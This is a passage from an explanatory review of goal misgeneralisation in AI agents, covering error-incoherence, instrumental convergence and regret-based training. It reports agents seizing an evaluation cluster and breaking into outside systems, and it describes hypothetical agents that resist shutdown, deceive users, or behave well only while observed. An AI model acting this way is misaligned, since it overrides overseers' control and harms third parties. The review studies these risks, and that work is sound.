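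RobertM objects that the small networks' bias came from lack of ability. They were bad at reaching the lowest point in the bowl and got stuck in similar places, but they had not learned to seek a different point. The experiment also had no proxy goal, such as an equivalent of a red door, that a network could learn instead, and every example led to the lowest point. It is therefore informative about how networks learn to follow a procedure, but it could not have produced goal misgeneralisation of the kind seen in CoinRun.

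### Combining several attempts

Ensembling makes a model more consistent by averaging its predictions over several attempts at the same question. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and combined them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers in a group, while bias stayed the same.

Suppose a model has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3.

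| Answers combined | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.43 |
| 32 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.109 | 0.09 |

Combining 32 answers removes nearly three-quarters of the error, and almost all of the remaining error is consistent. If 32 copies of the red-door robot voted on where to take a parcel, they would still choose the red door.

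Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent often can't return the world to its earlier state and try again. But it could compare several plans before acting, and they expect other kinds of error correction to have similar effects. So better error correction could make consistent mistakes a larger share of failures, even if today's failures are mostly inconsistent.

### Does inconsistency rule out a wrong goal?

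RobertM's main objection is that error-incoherence ignores the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost exactly 1, but it hardly ever departs from its target and could be extremely good at pursuing a goal. A broken model that always gives the same answer scores 0.

Bias does not show that a system has the wrong goal either. Hägele and colleagues describe consistent errors as resembling misalignment, but their formula can't distinguish a robot that seeks the red door from one that seeks the desk but has a faulty map.

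RobertM also points out that the paper largely assumes away deceptive systems, which would behave well during tests and pursue other goals later. The few errors such a system made in a test could be entirely random and would reveal nothing about what it planned to do.

Another commenter noted that the best strategy in some games is to act unpredictably. A perfect poker player bluffs at random, so its actions differ between identical hands. This is a problem when measuring the consistency of actions, but less so when measuring results, as the researchers did on SWE-bench by recording which tests the software passed.

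A commenter reasonably defended the paper by arguing that if capabilities generalise further than goals, capable systems should fail consistently, as the CoinRun agent did when it kept running to the end of the level. If they mostly fail inconsistently, this is at least weak evidence that their goals have generalised as well as their skills.

The strength of this evidence depends on the choice of test. The models that kept choosing option A after the correct answers moved would probably have had very low error-incoherence. Most of Hägele and colleagues' tasks did not separate an intended goal from a known proxy in this way. They involved answering questions and repairing software, which developers had already trained the models to do. Models that make inconsistent errors on such tasks could still make very consistent errors when a proxy and the intended goal call for different actions.

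The researchers' theoretical argument is weaker than their measurements. They say that very few possible systems that change over time optimise a fixed objective, so we shouldn't expect AI systems to do so without considerable effort. RobertM replies, quoting an answer from Claude Opus 4.5, that very few possible systems produce grammatical English either. Training still produces systems that do, because developers do not choose systems at random.

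### The revised paper

One of the researchers, replying to RobertM's post on behalf of the team, agreed with some of the criticism. The researcher said that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The experiments did not measure other things "coherence" could mean, such as how few errors a model makes or whether its errors within a single attempt are related. The researcher also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for alignment, especially of superintelligent systems.

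Hägele and colleagues use the term "error-incoherence" in the revised paper. In the revised blog post, they call their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures, where the original said "evidence". They describe the link between inconsistent errors and longer tasks as their most robust finding, and the link with model intelligence as inconsistent. In the paper's conclusion, they still make the bolder prediction that advanced AI will probably fail at complex tasks in ways that don't correspond to any stable goal.

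The researchers themselves give a reason why this might not last. They divide bias into two parts:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec

Bias_mesa is how far the model departs, on average, from the objective it was trained on. Bias_spec is how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. As models improve, variance and bias_mesa may both shrink towards zero, but greater capability will not correct a badly specified objective. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias_spec could then become the main source of error.

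Suppose bias_spec is always 2. An early model has a bias_mesa of 1 and a variance of 4, so its error is (1 + 2)² + 4 = 13, and its error-incoherence is 0.31. A later model has a bias_mesa of 0.1 and a variance of 0.04, so its error is (0.1 + 2)² + 0.04 = 4.45, and its error-incoherence is 0.01. The later model has less error, but nearly all of it comes from consistently pursuing the wrong objective.

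This would make specification gaming a larger share of failures. Bias_mesa includes both goal misgeneralisation and any consistent lack of skill, so the dispute with Soares is about whether it keeps shrinking in situations unlike training. The Hot Mess experiments suggest that larger models often have less bias on familiar kinds of task, but Soares's prediction is about situations far from those tasks.

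### How long can agents stay on task?

One commenter on RobertM's post found it absurd to suggest that agents were becoming less coherent while AI companies competed to make them complete longer tasks. Hägele and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 paper by Sinha and colleagues as evidence that larger models do better on long tasks. But agents can get better at long tasks even if their failures on them remain inconsistent.

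Suppose a task has n steps, each with the same chance p of success, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of completing the task is then pⁿ.

| Success rate per step | Steps the agent can complete half the time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Making errors ten times rarer lets the agent work about ten times as long. In this calculation, its failures are still random and longer tasks are more likely to fail. Real agents can also notice and repair some of their mistakes, which lets them work for longer than the table suggests.

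An agent can finish a long task without keeping the same goal throughout. In the simulated investment fund, several models that resisted direct pressure still drifted from their goal after reading the record of a model that had already drifted. Their consistency therefore depended on the contents of their context as well as on how long they had been working.

Agents can also persist in an aim their developers did not want, as OpenAI's did for days in the Hugging Face incident. One incident does not show how common this is, but those efforts lasted much longer than it takes to answer a GPQA question.

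## How much more dangerous is a wrong goal than a breakdown?

A wrong goal can do far more harm than a breakdown when the harm takes many well-chosen steps, such as breaking into a computer system and hiding the traces. When a single bad action is enough, as when driving a car on a motorway, a breakdown can be just as deadly. Most of the wrong goals researchers have found in trained agents did little damage. The reasons to expect much worse come from theory and from some recent incidents. The best-understood cause of those incidents was faulty rewards.

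### Harm that takes skill

Suppose a harmful outcome requires ten correct moves in a row, with four options each time. An agent that has lost its competence and moves at random will reach that outcome about once in a million attempts. An agent that is pursuing the outcome and gets each move right 95% of the time will reach it in about 60% of attempts. If the harm takes only one move, the chances are 25% and 95%, which is a much smaller ratio.

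*Goal Misgeneralization* argues on similar grounds that an agent that stays coherent can do significantly more harm than one that behaves randomly, as the paper's agent did when it followed the anti-expert.

But some systems can cause a disaster at any time with a single wrong action. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona, though no one has identified a wrong goal in the car. Its software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly.

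Breakdowns may be much more frequent than wrong goals. A thousand breakdowns that cost £100 each do more damage than one misdirected robot that costs £50,000. The argument that wrong goals are more dangerous is mainly about how bad the worst case can be.

### Optimising part of what matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that optimises only some of the things a person cares about. The person's utility U depends on L attributes of the world and rises whenever any of them rises. The robot increases a proxy utility that depends on only J of these attributes (J < L). A constraint limits which states of the world are possible, so the robot may have to lower one attribute to raise another.

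Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. With an invented starting point, the system might go through these stages:

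| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the utility rise together, so the designers have good reason to think the system is working. Later, each gain in the proxy lowers overall utility. The final gain of about 0.1 in the proxy uses up all the remaining diversity and well-being.

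The paper's first theorem generalises the last row. If the process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

These losses aren't always a disaster, because the gains may make up for them. The second theorem gives the condition under which they can't. For every level of utility u, the set of possible states with a utility of at least u must be compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. If this condition holds and a neglected attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to u or below, however low u is. If the condition doesn't hold, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

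Suppose a company cares about its delivery robot's speed, x, and corridor safety, y, and that x + y can't exceed 10. The robot optimises only speed. The table compares two utility functions the company might have.

| Speed x | Safety y | U = x + y | U = −2^(−x) − 2^(−y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −1 |
| 15 | −5 | 10 | −32 |
| 20 | −10 | 10 | −1,024 |

With the simple sum, speed can rise forever while utility stays at 10, so the condition fails and the robot does no harm. With the other function, each further loss of safety lowers utility twice as much as the last, and extra speed can't compensate. Many things people care about are probably more like the second case, since no amount of speed makes up for a building nobody can walk through.

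The theorem makes strong assumptions. The robot must keep optimising until the proxy is as high as it can get, and the proxy must always reward more of whatever it measures. "As many parcels as possible at the red door" meets the second condition, but "this parcel at the red door" doesn't, because the robot can finish the job and stop. In the real world, people also notice and intervene once things get bad enough.

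Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell were thinking of specification gaming, in which designers write down an incomplete goal. Their proof depends only on the goal the robot pursues, so it also applies to a goal of the same form that a robot learned from correct rewards.

A very small error in the reward can also be enough to keep an agent from its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward function that is correct except that it gives a little credit for a means to the real goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100, but an agent can do so only once every 1,000 steps, an average of 0.1 per step. If the faulty reward gives 5 for each step the agent has the means, the agent earns the most by keeping the means for ever and never reaching the goal. The agent that collected more keys than it had chests to open had similarly learned to overvalue a means, although its rewards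 were correct.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that a person can avoid the loss, at least in theory, by updating the proxy at regular intervals as the world changes. This works only if the robot accepts the updates.

### Why an agent might resist correction

Suppose a robot plans to put as many parcels as possible at the red door over the next year. It will put fewer there if an engineer switches it off or retrains it, so if it ranks plans by the number of parcels at that door, a plan that keeps the engineer away will score higher than one that doesn't. The same would be true if its goal were to collect coat stands. The idea that continued operation, money, computing power and access to other systems are useful for a great many goals is often called instrumental convergence.

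Suppose a robot can either accept shutdown or enter a hall that leads to nine rooms. If we rank these ten outcomes at random, shutdown comes first one time in ten, so 90% of the possible goals are best met by staying on.

Several further conditions have to hold before this matters:

- **Long-range aims.** If the robot cares only about its next step, it compares shutdown with standing in the hall, and a random ranking favours each half the time. A robot whose goal covers only the current parcel loses nothing if an engineer retrains it afterwards.
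- **Knowledge of its own situation.** A planner can't avoid the off switch if its model of the world doesn't include one. It also has to predict that people will retrain it if they find out what it is doing.
- **Opportunity.** A wheeled robot in an office can do little about a determined technician. An agent with internet access and the skill to break into other computers may be able to copy itself.

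An agent with the intended goal can also have a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't deliver parcels to the desk while switched off. But it has much less reason to hide its goal from people or prevent them from correcting it, so resistance to correction is a particular worry for agents that have learned the wrong goal.

### Three imagined agents

*Goal Misgeneralization* uses hypothetical systems to illustrate how a misgeneralised goal could become dangerous. None of them is evidence that this will happen.

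The mildest example is an assistant that schedules a user's social life. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the user usually met friends in restaurants, so the assistant learned to arrange meetings in restaurants rather than wherever the user preferred. When the pandemic begins and the user asks for a video call, the assistant argues for the restaurant and falsely claims that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. An incompetent scheduler might book the wrong day, but it wouldn't persuade the user to risk infection.

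The scheduler went wrong because "there is no pandemic" was true throughout its training. Many other facts are equally constant, such as the absence of a major world war. The paper suggests that if many powerful AI systems are in use, a change in one such fact could make a few of them fail, and those failures could create unfamiliar conditions for the rest.

The second imagined system writes code and submits it for human programmers to merge into their projects. Its goal is to get people to click the merge button, and for a long time the best way to do that is to write useful code. As its understanding of the world improves, it starts breaking into other computers to run copies of itself, stealing billions of dollars and bribing people to click. This agent meets all the conditions for resisting correction: a long-term aim, knowledge that researchers monitor it and could shut it down, and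 internet access. Shah and colleagues call the story quite implausible as written, but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

The remaining, more abstract example compares a model that does its task as intended with a deceptive model that has some other goal and knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly. Both score the same in training, like the robots that seek the desk and the red door, so good behaviour under observation can't rule out a deceptive model. The example doesn't show how likely training is to produce a deceptive model.

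### Are most goals that fit the training dangerous?

People who think a wrong goal is much more dangerous than a breakdown usually start from the counting argument, which says that most possible goals give an agent reason to avoid shutdown. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* extends this argument to goals that are compatible with an agent's training. Under simplifying assumptions, including that the agent learns one of these goals, the paper proves that an agent that first faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation is likely to avoid it. Training that never involved shutdown does little to remove goals that favour avoiding it.

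The easiest step of this argument to attack is inferring how likely each goal is from how many goals there are. Training doesn't pick a goal at random from all those that fit the data, which is why Brown and Young could predict most of their maze agents' clear preferences. The count also depends on how you divide up the outcomes. If the nine rooms are really nine versions of "still switched on", and all rank equally under a goal, the figure falls from 90% to 50%.

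Another objection is that a goal may be wrong without giving the agent any reason to seek power, as with the CoinRun agent's habit of running to the right. The harm from some wrong goals is even self-limiting. The agent that chopped down its forest had no trees left to chop, though a more far-sighted agent with the same goal would have left some standing so that it could keep chopping indefinitely.

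Defenders of the argument can reply that these agents were too simple to have long-range aims, and that companies are now training agents to pursue aims over days. This is a good reason not to be very reassured by game agents. But it doesn't establish the claim about most goals, because an agent trained on long tasks may still learn to stop when the task is done or when somebody tells it to. Whether it does depends on inductive bias and on what the training included, and we can't determine either by counting goals.

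### The evidence since 2023

In 2023, Hadshar reviewed the evidence that misaligned AI systems might seek power and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Hadshar found strong evidence of specification gaming but considered the evidence for goal misgeneralisation more speculative. The known examples were few, open to interpretation and harmless in themselves. Hadshar could not tell whether this was because the problem would never become serious or because AI systems were not yet goal-directed enough to show it.

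There were strong conceptual arguments and some formal proofs for power-seeking, but no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power. Hadshar judged the overall case "concerning but inconclusive". The review drew on interviews with six researchers, all of whom worked on existential risk from AI. Hadshar acknowledges that none of them were sceptics, but most still regarded the evidence as at least somewhat speculative.

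Hadshar also pointed out that a wrong goal cannot easily do large-scale harm, because it must be subtle enough that people still deploy the system where the stakes are high, yet lead to extremely different results once they do. A moderate version has already happened with a healthcare system deployed in 2019, which predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money was spent on Black patients because they had less access to care, so the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. The harm came from a flawed specification and involved no planning or resistance.

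The incidents of 2026 are much closer to what Hadshar was looking for. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) say that OpenAI's agents took over the computer cluster running their evaluation during the Hugging Face incident. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself, thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim for complete control.

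Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and he hopes precautions will make it much lower. He also says that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events supports any such number.

Anthropic's models have been involved in several incidents too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

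Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

The four cases may have resulted from a false belief rather than a wrong goal. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. A model that believed the testers could attack a real company while trying to do exactly what they had asked, although one would still want it to notice that the internet was real. This explanation fits the UK tests less well, because the institute had enabled internet access on purpose.

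Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition, though its authors say they have no expertise in AI. It adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Volition is probably the wrong test here, because the agents' behaviour fits the goal of satisfying the grader whether or not they had volition.

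Hadshar's statement that there were no public examples of misaligned power-seeking therefore needs revising. Agents have now taken over computers and broken into other organisations' systems for purposes their developers did not intend. But they did so briefly, as a way to pass tests, and OpenAI had reinforced similar cheating in an earlier training run. The incidents are much stronger evidence that wrong goals can cause serious harm than that correct feedback can produce wrong goals.

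### Low risk because of limited capability

The danger of a wrong goal today depends partly on what the most capable systems could do with it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things without detection. It argues separately that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

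In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

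The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

The reason for a low risk matters because some reasons last longer than others. Suppose the risk is the chance that a model has a dangerous goal, multiplied by the chance that it could cause a catastrophe if it did. These figures are invented:

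| Main reason the risk is low | Chance of a dangerous goal | Chance it could succeed now | Risk now | Risk if the chance of success rises to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good alignment | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Limited capability | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 5% |

The two models are equally safe today, but after the same improvement in capability, one is a hundred times as dangerous as the other. Safeguards could keep the chance of success down, but only if they improved as quickly as the models.

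METR had also relied partly on limited capability in its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. An assessment of this kind is out of date once a more capable model arrives.

How soon that happens is in dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

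According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Using a similar measure, OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress.

The other factor, the chance of a dangerous goal, is even harder to measure. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view.

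Even if capability improves gradually, warning signs may not appear gradually either. Hadshar cites a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues of agents trained on faulty rewards. The more capable agents departed further from the intended goal, and sometimes the change was very sudden.

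## Which training methods correct the goal and not only the skill?

Training can correct an agent's goal if it includes situations where the intended goal and the proxy goal require different actions, and if the reward is correct in those situations. Other kinds of variety in training mostly improve the agent's skill. In small games, researchers have corrected wrong goals by searching for the levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and training on them. Asking for help, using feedback from a language model, and keeping several candidate goals have each helped in at least one game, but there is less evidence for these methods.

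### Variety of the right kind

Training on more varied floor plans would make the delivery robot better at getting around, but it would not correct the robot's goal if the desk stood beside a red door in every plan.

Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues make this idea precise in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call each possible training situation a level, and they classify levels by comparing the intended goal with a proxy:

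- In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal.
- In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy is not optimal for the intended goal.

| Building | Type of level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Desk beside the red door | Non-distinguishing | The best route to the door is also the best route to the desk |
| Desk and red door at opposite ends | Distinguishing | A robot that goes to the door misses the desk |
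| Desk but no red door | Distinguishing | Any behaviour is equally good for the proxy, including behaviour that misses the desk |
| Desk and red door both behind a locked gate | Non-distinguishing | No behaviour achieves either goal |

The definition includes the phrase "at least one policy" because a robot that has learned to seek red doors might still happen to find the desk in the third building. A distinguishing level therefore does not expose every agent with the wrong goal.

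### Why a good average is not enough

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximise the average return, or total reward, over a fixed mixture of levels, but in practice it stops short of the maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this by assuming that training may produce any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best.

Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share afterwards. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that in each distinguishing level some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than C. By the first theorem, if α ≤ ε, training may produce a policy that is optimal for the proxy after training but falls short on the intended goal by more than βC on average.

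Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for a delivery to the desk and 0 otherwise, and can always reach either place. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing, a robot that always goes to the red door has an average return of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. The best possible average is 1, so this robot is within a 2% tolerance. If 95% of the buildings it meets after training are distinguishing, its average return there is 0.05.

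A larger share of distinguishing levels rules out this robot, but it may still admit one that goes to the wrong place in some of them:

| Distinguishing levels in training | Average return from always choosing the red door | Within the 2% tolerance? | Most distinguishing levels an admitted robot can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | Yes | All |
| 5% | 0.95 | No | 40% |
| 20% | 0.80 | No | 10% |

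The theorem shows what training might produce but doesn't establish what it usually produces. It leaves out inductive bias, which could favour the desk even when the average return barely favours it.

### Training against the worst case

The researchers' alternative uses regret, which is how much less return a policy obtains in a level than the best possible policy would:

regret = best possible return − policy's return

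A level-choosing program, called the adversary, searches for the mixture of levels where the policy's average regret is highest. The policy is then trained to make this highest regret as low as possible, an objective called minimax expected regret.

The robot that always goes to the red door has a regret of 1 in distinguishing levels and 0 in all others. The adversary can raise its average regret to 1 by choosing only distinguishing levels. A robot that always finds the desk has a regret of 0 whatever the adversary chooses. A tolerance of 0.02 therefore now excludes the red-door robot, however rare distinguishing levels were in the original mixture.

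By the second theorem, any policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret will be within ε of the best possible average return after training. This is because the adversary could have chosen the mixture of levels the agent meets after training, so the agent's regret on that mixture can't exceed its worst-case regret. If the adversary finds only a nearly worst mixture, the guarantee weakens by the amount that mixture's regret falls short of the worst case.

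Seeking high regret works better than seeking low reward, because an adversary that minimises reward can fill training with unsolvable mazes, which teach the agent nothing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried minimising reward, about 80% of the adversary's levels were unsolvable for most starting mixtures, and the agents did badly even in ordinary levels. An adversary that maximises regret gains nothing from unsolvable levels, because their regret is 0.

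The second theorem assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about the level. Suppose that in one building the desk is behind one of two identical doors and the robot may try only one. No policy can guarantee an average regret below 0.5 there. By the minimax standard, a robot with a regret of 0.5 in buildings where the desk is in plain sight would then do no worse than one with no regret in those buildings. The researchers prove a weaker guarantee for such cases and suggest that refining the method could restore the stronger one.

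### Mice, cheese and keys

The researchers tested these ideas in three maze games, based partly on Langosco and colleagues' games. In standard training, the computer drew levels at random from a fixed mixture. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy | Share at which standard training mostly gave the right goal |
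|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | About 10% |

With smaller shares of levels that distinguished the goal from the proxy, the agents still did well in levels where the two matched and pursued the proxy effectively in the others, so they had not simply lost their competence. The share needed depends on the game, since 2% was enough to remove about two-thirds of such failures in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment.

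Whether a method corrects the goal also depends on how prominent the proxy is. In the dish game, the agent's view represented the dish in six grids of numbers and the cheese in one. When the researchers used one grid for each, even standard training became fairly resistant to the wrong goal. Extra grids for the dish made standard training much more likely to fail, but had little effect on most of the regret-based methods.

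The simpler regret-based method kept a store of levels with high estimated regret and trained the agent on them repeatedly. A more flexible method also made small random changes to these levels and kept the changed versions that gave high regret. In most cases, both methods greatly increased the share of distinguishing levels in training. In the corner game, when 1% of the original levels were distinguishing, every regret-based method led the agent to the cheese, while standard training failed. The most flexible method, when given the exact regret, worked well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

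These methods took roughly twice as long to run, but giving standard training more time was a poor substitute. When the researchers extended it from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion in the dish game, the agent gradually stopped pursuing the dish if 0.1% of levels were distinguishing. With smaller shares, it still did worse than most regret-based methods had done in 200 million steps.

A training method can only replay levels it has encountered. In the main experiments, the random changes moved walls and starting points but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. In a further experiment, the changes could move the cheese or alter the numbers of keys and chests. The adversary then corrected the agent's goal even when the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels. The researchers had to make the misleading feature adjustable for this to work, but they did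 not have to tell the program which feature it was.

### When the adversary misjudges regret

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return. In keys and chests, the researchers calculated this return by checking 21,600 possible orders of collection in each maze, which is practical only because the mazes are small. Their more realistic method estimated the best possible return as the highest return the agent had ever obtained in a level.

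With this estimate, the most flexible method did worse than standard training in keys and chests. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a maze but has never opened more than one, because it spends its time collecting keys. If it opens one on average, its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although its true regret is about 2, so the adversary discards a maze that would have corrected the agent.

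*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable to calculate in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy. Its method instead favours levels that an agent sometimes solves but has not mastered. This may work poorly for correcting goals, because an agent that always goes to the red door never solves a level where the desk is elsewhere, so the method would not favour that level.

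*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes an estimate of regret that identifies challenging levels better than earlier estimates. Combined with a level generator that receives more frequent feedback, it consistently outperforms existing methods, especially in larger environments. The aim is better generalisation overall, but a more accurate estimate should also make a wrong goal easier to detect.

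Even with a perfect estimate, two of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' assumptions would remain: that developers can train an agent in distinguishing levels once they have identified them, and that the reward in those levels reliably favours the intended goal. Both hold in a maze, where a program can move the cheese and detect when the mouse reaches it. They are harder to satisfy for an agent that works for months inside a company, because the situations that matter may be expensive to simulate and hard to judge.

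### Asking for help

If developers can't produce the right situations in training, an agent might still recognise an unfamiliar one and ask what to do. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. One agent was trained with the coin always at the end of the level. An "expert" agent, trained with coins in random places, stood in for a human supervisor. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose the next move.

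The first agent asked when it was unsure which move to make. Each of the five measures of uncertainty tested improved its results in levels with randomly placed coins. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it came across a coin in the middle of the level, even though the coin's position was what had changed since training.

The researchers also tried a program that detects unusual observations. It worked somewhat better using the agent's internal activity than using the raw image. But an agent that asked for help at random moments did about as well as agents with this program, and significantly better than agents that relied on uncertainty to decide when to ask. The random agent probably gained because it asked earlier, while the expert could still guide it to the coin. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the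 expert's control rather than from recognising when to ask.

To see how much better the timing of calls to the expert could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on levels with random coins. Each helper decided at every step whether the agent or the expert should move, and both did far better than the earlier methods. The helper given the picture called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper given only the agent's internal activity called the expert 6.1% of the time when a coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to call the expert near ledges, where coins often were.

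The researchers suspect that the agent's internal activity did not represent the coin at all, in which case the agent could hardly have noticed that the coin was in the wrong place. Their suspicion fits the earlier finding that a coin had no discernible effect on the predictions of a CoinRun agent's critic.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for deciding when to ask an expert for help, with several kinds of environment and no contact with experts during training. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that in general an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent can learn, both the agent's regret and its rate of asking can fall towards zero.

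### Feedback from a language model

A language model may be able to recognise a misleading pattern that the agent can't. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 Turbo to supervise an agent in the maze where the cheese is always near the upper right corner. Their method had four steps:

1. They trained the agent for two-thirds of the planned time, then showed GPT-4 examples of its routes and asked how its goal might fail to generalise. In 80% of the queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the training did not separate the cheese from its location.
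2. They ran the agent in mazes with cheese in random places and asked GPT-4 which of two routes it preferred, for 1,800 pairs of routes.
3. They trained a reward model to predict these preferences.
4. They finished the agent's training in the original mazes, using the reward model's scores instead of the game's reward.

In the third step, if the reward model gives two routes total scores of s₁ and s₂, the predicted probability that GPT-4 prefers the first is

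P = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂))

A route that leads to the corner and misses the cheese should therefore receive a low score.

The researchers repeated the experiment with the cheese confined to corner regions of different sizes. The agent reached the cheese more often than an agent trained on the game's reward throughout in seven cases, and about as often in three. There was no gain with the smallest region, where the cheese was always in the same place. Every route to the corner in the original mazes was then also a route to the cheese, so there was nothing for even a perfect reward model to correct.

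The method still requires mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, because GPT-4 has to judge routes in those mazes. It is most useful when developers can observe the agent in such situations but can't score it automatically.

GPT-4 was much better at judging routes than at finding them. It correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese in 77% of 100 cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. It solved only 10% of 50 mazes itself, all of them needing three moves or fewer. This is weak evidence for Millidge's view that judging is easier than doing, and newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4.

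A different problem arises when the training data contains unwanted behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) studies ways to teach a language model new capabilities without the accompanying unwanted traits. It discusses earlier work that used a prompt to ask for the bad behaviour during training. The prompt seems to make the behaviour less surprising, so there is less pressure on the model to learn it as a permanent trait. This may help with effects such as emergent misalignment, but it does not address a proxy goal that fits data with no unwanted behaviour. Alignment midtraining had little effect on how agents behaved. Researchers would have to find a network's goal before they could edit it directly.

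### Keeping more than one candidate goal

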